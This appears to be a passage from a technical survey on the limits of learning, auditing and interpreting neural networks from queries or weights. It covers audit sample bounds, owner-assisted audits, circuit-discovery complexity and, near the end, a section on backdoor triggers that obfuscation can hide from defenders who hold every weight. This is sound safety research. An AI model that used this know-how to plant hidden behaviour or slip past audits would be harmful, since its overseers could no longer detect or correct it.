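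A learner with 51 per cent accuracy would also help the player tell the keyed function from a random one, although the player would need more test inputs. A learner that worked for only 1 per cent of keys would help too, because the player could check whether its predictions were good before guessing. The function is therefore hard to learn for nearly every key.

The obstacle is computation, not a lack of information. With a 128-bit key, Servedio's sample bound shows that about 9,300 random examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy, but searching for the key at a billion keys per second could take about 10²² years.

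Some global facts about a pseudorandom function are still easy to find. Flipping any one bit of a random input must change the output about half of the time, since otherwise someone could use the difference to tell the function from a truly random one. A few dozen queries per bit therefore show that every bit affects the output. But the investigator cannot get an imitation or a readable surrogate that predicts the outputs noticeably better than guessing.

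### From threshold gates to ReLU networks

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least t of its inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. If c is the number of inputs that are on, two ReLU units compute the gate exactly:

ReLU(c − t + 1) − ReLU(c − t)

For a majority of three bits, t is 2, and the formula gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 as c goes from 0 to 3. An AND gate on k inputs is a threshold gate with t = k, and an OR gate has t = 1. A NOT gate computes 1 − x, which the weights of the next layer can absorb. A circuit with L layers of gates therefore becomes a ReLU network with L hidden layers and at most twice as many units as the circuit has gates.

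Threshold circuits with a few layers can multiply long lists of numbers, which is the main step in computing Naor and Reingold's function. Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks later found a function that needs only four layers of gates and is pseudorandom under the same Diffie–Hellman assumption.

These circuits take bits as input, but an investigator can query a ReLU network on any real numbers. Chen and colleagues extend the function to real inputs with Daniely and Vardi's lift, which adds two hidden layers. Anyone who can query f_s on bits can also answer any query to the lifted network. To do so, they replace each positive coordinate with 1 and every other coordinate with 0, query f_s at those bits, subtract the known penalties and apply the final ReLU. A query on real inputs therefore reveals no more than one query on bits.

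Gradients don't help either. The inputs to the units that compute f_s change only when some coordinate is very close to zero, and there the penalty has already made the output zero. The kinks of these units therefore never appear in the output, so methods that recover weights from kinks can't use them.

### Hardness at six hidden layers

Assuming the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, Chen and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every polynomial-size ReLU network with six hidden layers to a mean squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs. This holds even if the learner can query the label of any input and return any efficient program. Four of the layers implement the circuit, and the other two implement the lift.

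An average squared error of 1/16 is not a strict standard of accuracy. Always answering ½ gives an error of about ¼. A prediction that rounds to the wrong bit is off by at least ½, so its squared error is at least ¼, and an average of 1/16 therefore allows up to a quarter of the rounded predictions to be wrong. By contrast, the theorem for two hidden layers and random examples rules out only an error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

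The same proof works with pseudorandom functions based on learning with errors, a problem that adds small random errors to the labels instead of rounding them. Networks with a constant number of layers can also compute these functions, but Chen and colleagues do not give the number.

This leaves a gap between one hidden layer, where label queries always succeed, and six. Daniely and Granot's algorithm recovers many networks with two hidden layers, but not all of them. Chen and colleagues know of pseudorandom functions with four layers of gates that are based on widely believed assumptions, but none with fewer layers. Whether three layers are enough is a long-standing open question in circuit complexity. If so, networks with five hidden layers would be hard to learn.

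Chen and colleagues also have a lift that adds only one hidden layer, but it requires the function's output to depend on a single whole number with polynomially many possible values, such as the number of bits that are on. Pseudorandom functions need not have this form.

### General and structured lattices

The other hardness theorems in this area rely on lattice problems such as learning with errors, in which the learner sees a table of random numbers and noisy labels computed from a secret. The numbers in the table are all independent for a general lattice, but for a structured lattice each row follows from an earlier one by a simple rule, such as shifting the entries. A 1,000-by-1,000 table then takes 1,000 numbers to describe instead of a million, which makes cryptography faster but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. The best-known structured version is ring learning with errors,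 or Ring-LWE.

In *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019) used Ring-LWE to show that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn on uniform bits, even for a quantum computer that makes label queries on many inputs at once. They also proved that circuits with two layers of threshold gates are hard to learn from examples when the learner must handle any input distribution.

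| Hard to learn | Access | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks with six hidden layers | Label queries | Diffie–Hellman | Chen and colleagues |
| ReLU networks with some constant number of hidden layers | Label queries | General lattices | Chen and colleagues |
| Threshold circuits of constant depth | Label queries, including quantum ones | Structured lattices | Arunachalam and colleagues |
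| Threshold circuits with two layers, any input distribution | Examples, including quantum ones | General lattices | Arunachalam and colleagues |
| ReLU networks with two hidden layers, uniform grid | Random examples | General lattices | Qian |

### The cryptographic results of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic published several results about lattices. The main one is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows roughly like n raised to a power of log n, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential.

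*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), concludes that using the algorithm against the current US post-quantum encryption standards would take far more computation than previously known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it is not yet clear whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break systems in use.

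The algorithm matters more for learning theory than for deployed encryption. The learning theorems concern running times as problems grow without limit, so an algorithm too slow to use in practice can still make their assumptions false. One result by Arunachalam and colleagues assumes that no quantum algorithm solves Ring-LWE in quasi-polynomial time and concludes that no quantum learner can learn the threshold circuits that fast. If the new algorithm covers the version of Ring-LWE they use, the assumption is false and the result no longer supports its conclusion. The same applies to their result for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which needs an even stronger assumption. Their result about polynomial-time learners is unaffected, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm is not a polynomial one.

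CIRG reports that Anthropic found no faster classical or quantum attack on the main cryptosystems that use general lattices, by contrast, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind these systems. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence of their security. These findings give slightly more reason to believe both the label-query theorem based on learning with errors and Qian's theorem.

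Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm breaks the Diffie–Hellman assumption in polynomial time, so the theorem for six hidden layers does not apply to an investigator with a large quantum computer.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They did not name the algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell whether the findings affect the Diffie–Hellman assumption. For now, the lattice version better supports the limit on label queries, though its exact depth is unknown.

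### When no candidate fits perfectly

Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even when the investigator knows exactly what kind of network produces the answers. Often the investigator has a different aim, such as finding the small decision tree that comes closest to a large network, when there may be no tree that matches it exactly. Learning theorists call this problem agnostic learning.

In 2009, Vitaly Feldman proved that label queries do not help with agnostic learning if the method has to work for every input distribution. Any class that is efficiently learnable with label queries in this setting is also efficiently learnable from random examples alone.

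The proof turns a learner that uses label queries into one that doesn't. The new learner collects a large sample of random examples and runs the original learner on a distribution limited to that sample. It answers each query with the recorded label if the input is in the sample, and with 0 otherwise. The original learner's guarantee still holds because it covers every possible target function, and the zeros don't affect the error because inputs outside the sample have zero probability under this distribution. The original learner must therefore return a program that does almost as well on the sample as the best member of the class.

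If the sample is large compared with the length of the program, this accuracy carries over to the original distribution. With about 35 million examples, for instance, there is a 99 per cent chance that every 10,000-bit program has an error rate on the sample within one percentage point of its error rate on the distribution.

This explains why the query methods for finding short lists of features needed uniform or independent inputs. When the input distribution is fixed, label queries can help even if no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. Feldman showed that they do for one class on uniform inputs, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Finding the parity that best fits a function is probably another example, because it is easy with label queries but no efficient method is known that uses only random examples.

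### Ruling out rare behaviour

Even a network that is easy to imitate can contain behaviour that queries are unlikely to find. Suppose an investigator wants to show that a network does not output 1 on any of N inputs. If the first N − 1 inputs all return 0, a network that outputs 1 only on the last input would have given the same answers, so in the worst case the investigator must query all N. Choosing the queries at random does not help much. If the exceptional input is equally likely to be any of the N, m different queries find it with probability m/N, so a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires querying 95 per cent of the inputs.

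A single ReLU unit can behave in this way on three on–off inputs:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The unit outputs 1 on (1, 0, 1) and 0 on the other seven inputs. A similar unit with 20 binary inputs outputs 1 on only one of about a million combinations. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word prompts.

An investigator can get by with fewer queries if it is enough to show that a behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs on a share ε of inputs, each random query misses it with probability 1 − ε. The chance that m independent queries all miss it is

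(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm)

To reduce the chance of missing a behaviour to 5 per cent, the investigator needs about ln(20)/ε random queries, or roughly 3/ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs that trigger it. For a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million, this is about 3 million queries. After one million queries, the chance of having missed it is still 37 per cent. If 10,000 random queries find nothing, the investigator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the behaviour affects fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, up to 30,000 of them could show the behaviour.

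Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often a limited audit fails to detect that a model leaks a secret. They planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal its secret. An auditor who tried 256 prompts chosen at random from the set would have missed every leak in 41 per cent of these cases on average. Such an audit misses a single leaking prompt 94 per cent of the time and misses all the leaking prompts about 40 per cent of the time when there are 14.

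Even checking every prompt establishes the verdict only for the exact conditions of the test. Feng and Stiller found that running prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases.

### Passive and adaptive evaluators

The inputs in a test may also differ from those a system meets in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers hardly ever test in snow but that a customer drives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test inputs that trigger a failure, δ the share in use, and L the difference in average loss between inputs that trigger the failure and those that don't. A passive evaluator draws m random test inputs and estimates the average loss in use. For any such evaluator, there is a case in which the expected error of the estimate is at least

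(δL/4)·(1 − ε)ᵐ

To see why, compare a safe system with one that fails on the trigger inputs. Their average losses in use differ by δL. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the test contains no trigger input, and the two systems give identical results. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both, which is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. If each system is equally likely, the expected error is at least half of that.

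Suppose snow makes up 0.1 per cent of test drives and 90 per cent of the customer's drives, and the unsafe car fails on every snowy drive. After 100 test drives, the expected error is at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 5,000, the lower bound falls to 0.0015.

An adaptive evaluator can choose each input after seeing the earlier results, and can test inputs that would hardly ever come up at random. Someone who suspects that snow is a problem can simply test the car in snow. For adaptive evaluators, Srivastava proves a much smaller lower bound:

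(εL/4)·(1 − mε)

With the same ε and L, this is only about 0.0002 after 100 queries. The proof places the trigger inputs at random, so the evaluator cannot tell where to look. But on average the triggers are then as rare in use as in testing, so missing them causes only a small error in the estimate. Srivastava proves a larger gap only under a cryptographic assumption, and Feng and Stiller likewise cite work showing that deliberately hidden behaviour can be impossible to detect with queries.

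### Audits with the owner's help

A model's owner can do much of the work of an audit, even if the auditor doesn't trust the owner. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies audits of averages, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. In the simplest case, the owner claims a particular rate, and the auditor wants to tell whether the claim is correct or off by at least a gap g. An auditor working alone must evaluate on the order of 1/g² outputs. For a gap of one percentage point, this means about 40,000 outputs when the rate is near one half.

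With the owner's help, the auditor can do the following:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs and send it to the owner.
2. Receive the owner's evaluation of the model's output on each input.
3. Check that the average of these evaluations is close to the claimed rate.
4. Evaluate a small random selection of the outputs independently and reject the claim if any result differs from the owner's.

Suppose the sample contains 160,000 inputs, so that its average falls within a quarter of a percentage point of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. If the true rate differs from the claim by a full point, the owner must falsify at least 0.5 per cent of the evaluations to make the average look right. By checking 600 outputs, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false evaluation. If the gap is one tenth as large, the auditor needs 6,000 evaluations, compared with 4 million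 for an auditor working alone.

The saving also depends on how the auditor obtains the inputs. With real data, such as records of conversations, the auditor must still collect about 1/g² inputs unless the rate is close to 0 or 1, as Couteau and colleagues prove. If the inputs come from a generator that both parties can run with chosen random seeds, the auditor needs only about 1/g of them, but these synthetic inputs may not resemble those the model will receive in use. The table leaves out constant factors.

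| Source of inputs | Owner's help | Inputs the auditor obtains | Outputs the auditor evaluates | Outputs the owner evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | No | 1/g² | 1/g² | None |
| Real data | Yes | 1/g² | 1/g | 1/g² |
| Shared generator | Yes | 1/g | 1/g | 1/g² |

The owner's full list of evaluations is about 1/g² bits long. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol for the shared generator that needs only about 1/g bits of communication, apart from logarithmic factors and the length of a random seed. They also prove that any protocol requires at least on the order of 1/g evaluations by the auditor and 1/g² by both parties combined.

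The auditor and the owner may honestly disagree about some outputs, such as whether an answer is harmful. If their average disagreement is κ, the protocol for this situation works as long as the gap g is greater than 2κ, but it needs more evaluations as g approaches 2κ. With a gap of 0.01 and a disagreement of 0.003, both parties need about six times as many evaluations as they would if they always agreed. With the same gap and a disagreement of 0.005 or more, the guarantee no longer applies.

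This approach can verify accuracy, fairness between groups and other properties that can be expressed as averages, provided that the auditor can run the same model and the owner does not change it during the audit. It helps little with rare behaviour. If the owner claims that a model never does something it does on one input in a million, the owner needs to falsify only about one evaluation in a million. The auditor would still have to evaluate about 3 million outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a falsified evaluation.

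## Does access to the weights remove the limits?

The weights give an investigator a complete description of the function, so no information limit remains. For example, an investigator can tell from the weights of the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) that (1, 0, 1) is the only binary input that activates it. If a network computes a pseudorandom function in the straightforward way, its weights contain the key, which no feasible set of label queries would reveal. But questions about the joint behavior of many units can still take an infeasible amount of computation to answer.

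Suppose a network has one hidden unit for each condition in a logic puzzle about on–off inputs. The condition "bit 1 is on, or bit 2 is off, or bit 3 is on" fails only when the bits are 0, 1 and 0. Its unit computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If the network subtracts the sum of these units from 1, its output is positive exactly when the input satisfies every condition. Deciding whether the output is ever positive therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

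This is the 3-SAT problem. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Here, the proof is an input with a positive output. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. All known algorithms for it take superpolynomial time in the worst case.

Three related classes matter for questions about networks:

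- **coNP** contains problems where a "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof, such as whether the output is never positive.
- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many inputs give a positive output.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Theorists believe some of these would remain hard even for someone who could solve NP problems instantly.

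Having few inputs does not always make a network easy to analyze. Grohe and colleagues proved that some very simple questions about a network's function are NP-complete even when it has a single real-valued input, if its depth is unlimited. A deep network can fold the number line in half at each layer, so after 30 folds its output can have about a billion linear pieces.

### Explaining predictions from the weights

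*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies questions about a single prediction by a yes-or-no classifier, such as whether changing at most k features would change the label. This question is hard for networks because they can encode the vertex cover problem. Given a graph with one input bit per vertex, a network can compute 1 minus the sum of ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v) over all edges (u, v). The output is positive exactly when every edge has at least one vertex switched on. Starting with every bit off, the smallest number of changes that makes the output positive is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for a triangle.

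A second question is whether fixing some set of at most k features at their current values guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) added global versions, in which the set must determine the label for every input. The table shows how hard these questions are for three kinds of model.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
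|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing k features change this label? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does this set of features guarantee this label? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does this set determine the label for every input? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features guarantee this label? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do any k features determine the label for every input? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
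| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For networks and trees, finding the smallest set of features that determines the output is easier for all inputs together than for one prediction. In a majority vote over 21 bits that are all on, any 11 bits guarantee the result, so this one prediction has 352,716 smallest explanations. But only one smallest set determines the result for every input, and it contains all 21 bits. Bassan and colleagues proved that this set is always unique when every combination of feature values is possible. An investigator can therefore find it by trying to remove each feature once, in any order. For a network with 21 features, this takes 21 checks, although each check is coNP-complete.

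A linear classifier can be hard to analyse globally even when its weights are easy to read. Take the rule "accept if 6x₁ + 10x₂ + 16x₃ + x₄ is at least 23", where each feature is 0 or 1. The last feature matters only when the other terms add up to exactly 22, which happens when x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is 0. If the threshold were 21, the last feature would never matter, because no combination of the other terms adds up to 20. With many features and large weights, finding out whether some combination reaches an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

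Replacing the network with an ensemble of simpler models does not necessarily help. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that explaining the predictions of an ensemble of decision trees is hard even when each tree has constant size. The problem is tractable for a small number of trees, but it is hard for an ensemble of only two linear models.

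Some problems are hard in general but manageable when one number is small. For example, finding a vertex cover of size k takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, so for k = 10 the exponential part is only 1,024. Such problems are called fixed-parameter tractable. By contrast, theorists believe that no algorithm for finding k vertices that are all connected to each other has a running time whose exponential part depends only on k. Barceló and colleagues used this distinction to compare shallow and deep networks. Under a standard type of assumption in this theory, the question about changing k features is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, when the weights in both have few digits.

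### Proving that an input is unnecessary

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied when an input, such as a sensor or a form field, can be removed without changing any decision. If a compact program computes the decisions, determining whether a single input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, even with only two possible actions.

Finding a sufficient set of inputs within a given size limit can get harder if some combinations of inputs never occur. For example, if two sensors always agree, either one can be removed, but not both, so the investigator also has to choose which inputs to keep. The problem then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

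Simas also examined a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier's decision-tree structure let Simas obtain the second result by comparing the regions covered by its leaves instead of testing every input.

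### Finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the corresponding questions about a network's hidden units. Three of them are:

- **Sufficient circuit:** can at most u units, with all others removed, reproduce the network's output?
- **Ablation:** does removing some set of at most u units change the output?
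- **Patching:** are there at most k units whose activations, copied from one input, make the network give that input's output on a chosen set of other inputs?

All three problems are NP-complete for specified inputs. Finding a sufficient circuit that works for every possible input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problems remain hard even if the network is shallow and the circuit is small, because there is probably no algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the network's depth and the circuit's size.

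Approximation does not solve these problems either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. They also proved that no such algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms, though this does not rule out guaranteeing some fixed ratio, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size. Allowing an algorithm to fail on a few cases or with a small probability does not help in the worst case.

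A more modest but feasible goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one known unit whose removal would change that output. To find one, the investigator puts the units in some order and tests the network with different numbers of units removed from the start of the list. The full network gives the right output and the empty network does not, so at some point removing one more unit makes the output wrong. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million units. The units left just before that point form the circuit, which may still contain many unnecessary units.

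Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common circuit-finding methods achieve roughly this when they remove components one at a time. These methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to find the smallest circuit reliably. A circuit that works on the test inputs may still fail on others.

It is also feasible to test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k units from a chosen group. The number of subsets to test grows exponentially only with the size of the group, and a group of 20 units has about a million subsets in total.

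Like the hardness results for learning, these theorems concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode hard puzzles, and SAT solvers often solve large practical problems even though SAT is hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues note that the NP-complete circuit problems could be translated into SAT and given to these solvers. This approach is unlikely to work for finding circuits that are correct on every input, because an efficient translation of that problem into SAT would mean that Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP.

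### Certified circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verifiers to certify circuits over continuous regions of inputs. A verifier computes bounds on a network's possible outputs over a region. To compare a network with a circuit, the method combines them into one network that takes a single input and returns both outputs. The verifier then checks that the outputs don't differ by more than a set amount anywhere in the region.

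The experiments used small image classifiers. For each data set, the method searched for 100 circuits by removing components one at a time. The experiments compared these circuits with ones found by testing only sample inputs. In the table, a component is a neuron for MNIST and a convolutional filter for the other data sets.

| Data set | Components in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Components in certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
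|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 13 | 19% | 16 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16 | 47% | 19 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 29 | 28% | 30 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 6 | 10% | 7 | 3 minutes |

Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find, but most of them failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits all held throughout the region and had only a few more components than the sampled ones. But the regions were small neighbourhoods around chosen images, so the certificates do not cover the whole input space. According to the paper, verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

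A certified circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a network has six components that output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components do, so its output always equals x₂. The first three components form a valid circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both the second and third leaves the first, which gives the right output by itself.

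To check how close a circuit is to the smallest valid one, the method searches for small groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. If enlarging a valid circuit never makes it invalid, every valid circuit must include at least one component from each group. The size of the smallest set that does so is therefore a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit, and in some runs the certified circuits matched this limit.

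### Decision trees from activations

Finding the smallest decision tree for a function is NP-hard even with a complete description of the function. In 2024, Boix-Adserà developed a theory of distillation, which means replacing a network with a simpler model, and showed that using the network's activations can make extracting a tree feasible. The main assumption is that the activations linearly encode the tree's intermediate steps. For example, if a path in the tree requires bit 3 to be on and bit 7 to be off, some weighted sum of the activations should be 1 for inputs that meet both conditions and 0 for all others.

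The investigator runs the network on random inputs and uses linear regression to test which single-bit conditions are readable. They keep those conditions, add one more bit to each, and test again. Finally, they assemble the kept conditions into a tree.

The search stays manageable because a layer can make only a limited number of conditions readable. A condition on four bits, written as a polynomial, contains the product of those bits, which no condition on a different set of four contains. A layer of 500 units can therefore make conditions exactly readable for at most 500 sets of four bits, or 8,000 conditions. With 100 input bits, adding a fifth bit to each condition gives about 1.5 million candidates, compared with 2.4 billion without the activations.

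The theorem also limits how large the weights in these sums may be. It does not apply if the network computes the same function in a way that leaves the intermediate steps unreadable. Even if a condition is readable, the network may not use it, so the tree explains the network's function but not necessarily its mechanism.

### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, uses a model's weights to estimate averages, including how often the model does something harmful. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million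 samples in total, and multiply the results.

An investigator who has the weights can sometimes calculate a quantity without sampling. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5, and a formula gives the average output of the unit ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) as 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Random sampling would need about 85,000 inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01. A formula also gives the chance that the unit's output exceeds 25, which is about 3 in 10 million. With sampling, an investigator would need about 10 million inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this happen even once.

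In deeper layers, the inputs no longer follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, therefore track quantities called cumulants. The first two kinds are the averages and covariances of the activations, and the higher ones measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. The method updates these quantities layer by layer, using the network's weights. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

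For networks of width n and fixed depth with random weights, Wu and colleagues proved that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to be at most about 1/n. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

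These networks were untrained, with random weights. The theorem treats depth as fixed, and the method gets worse with depth faster than sampling does. The method also requires a precise mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for simulated environments but not for the text people send to a language model. ARC has reported some progress on trained two-layer networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reports that methods using a model's internals also beat plain sampling in the team's earlier work on rare outputs.

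ARC conjectures that, for any network, a suitable explanation of its structure would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does, in about the same time. This "matching sampling principle" is compatible with the NP-hardness results because an algorithm that only matches sampling need not find rare inputs. If a network gives a positive output on only one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, sampling would almost certainly miss it. ARC expects much better results when a network has a lot of structure, but has not proved this.

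The explanation in the conjecture is a formal object for an algorithm to use. It can be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train models until the estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small, which would not require anyone to understand the models.

### Detecting a changed function

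Suppose an attacker has changed a network's output on one input, the trigger. The defender has the changed network but not the original, and must decide whether a given input is the trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker may change the output on only a tiny share of inputs. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied this game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center.

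If the original function belongs to a class that is easy to learn, the defender can train a new model on random inputs labelled by the changed network. Suppose training takes 1,000 examples and the attacker changed the output on one input in a million. There is at least a 99.9 per cent chance that none of the examples is affected and the new model learns the original function. If the new model is 99 per cent accurate, it almost always gives the original label on the trigger, and its disagreement with the changed network reveals the attack.

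Detection can also be easier than learning. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning decision trees from uniformly random examples, but a defender who can read the tree can count the tests an input passes through. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, fewer than 1 per cent of random inputs pass through 17 or more tests. Suppose the trigger passes through at most 16 tests in both the original tree and the changed one. Then every input that matches the trigger on those 32 or fewer bits also gets different outputs from the two trees, and at least one input in 2³² (about four billion) does so. If the attacker changed fewer inputs than that, the trigger almost certainly passes through at least 17 tests in the changed tree.

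For general programs, the defender can fail even with the full code, because the code may be obfuscated. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is very hard to understand. Ideally, the new code would reveal only what an investigator could learn from label queries. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Some programs reveal a secret when given code that behaves like the program itself. Anyone with the obfuscated code can run it on itself and learn the secret, but someone with only label queries has no such code to submit.

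Cryptographers therefore use a weaker form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Christiano and colleagues combined this with a pseudorandom function whose output can be changed at one input without revealing which input. If both tools are secure, no efficient defender can recognise the trigger, even with access to the whole program.

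This result carries over to neural networks, because ReLU networks can reproduce any circuit of logic gates. An efficient defender can read every weight of such a network and still have no reliable way to recognise the trigger. However, someone would have to build the network deliberately, and known general-purpose obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use. The theorem rules out a detection method that works on every network, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training hides changes in this way.

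## Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

The networks that people want to understand are not deliberate constructions. They come from gradient descent, which could not have found them if they were as hard to learn as a large parity. Set out in full, this objection to applying the lower bounds has five premises:

1. Gradient descent found the network in a feasible number of steps.
2. Gradient descent works through averages, so it finds only functions that statistical queries can find.
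3. An investigator can repeat the training, using the same data or the network's own outputs as labels.
4. The repeat will find the same function.
5. Knowing the function answers the investigator's questions.

The first premise is true of any trained network, and it already excludes some hard functions. Boix-Adserà quotes a bound by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon for networks that learn the parity of a random subset of n bits from average gradients with some added noise. The expected accuracy is at most

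½ + (R/σ)·T·√W / 2^(n/4)

where R is the largest change that one step can make to a weight, σ is the size of the noise, T is the number of steps and W is the number of weights. With 200 bits, a million weights, 100,000 steps and noise a thousandth the size of R, the network is right at most 50.01 per cent of the time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) shows that noisy stochastic gradient descent on a random parity gives weights that look just like the result of training on random labels.

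Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that practical targets must have some property that worst-case targets lack. The objection depends on whether that property also helps an investigator.

### Gradient descent and statistical queries

The second premise is false in general. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network of polynomial size can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. Gradient descent that uses the full average gradient, or large enough batches, cannot do this.

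*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the boundary between these cases depends on the number of examples in a batch, b, and the precision of the gradients, ρ, where the gradients lie between −1 and 1. If b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent can imitate any learner that uses examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. With a precision of about 0.001 and 1,000 input bits, the first limit is 128 examples and the second is about 7 million. It is unknown what gradient descent can learn between the two limits. Finer precision raises both limits, so with enough precision, gradient descent can imitate any such learner at any fixed batch size.

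The imitation needs a specially designed network. Part of it extracts individual examples from the gradients, and the rest runs the other algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Nobody trains networks this way in practice, so the second premise could still hold for standard networks with random starting weights.

### Staircase functions and leap complexity

For standard networks, the order in which a function's parts become learnable seems to matter most. Code each bit as 1 when off and −1 when on, and compare these two functions of three hidden bits:

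f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃  and  g = x₁x₂x₃

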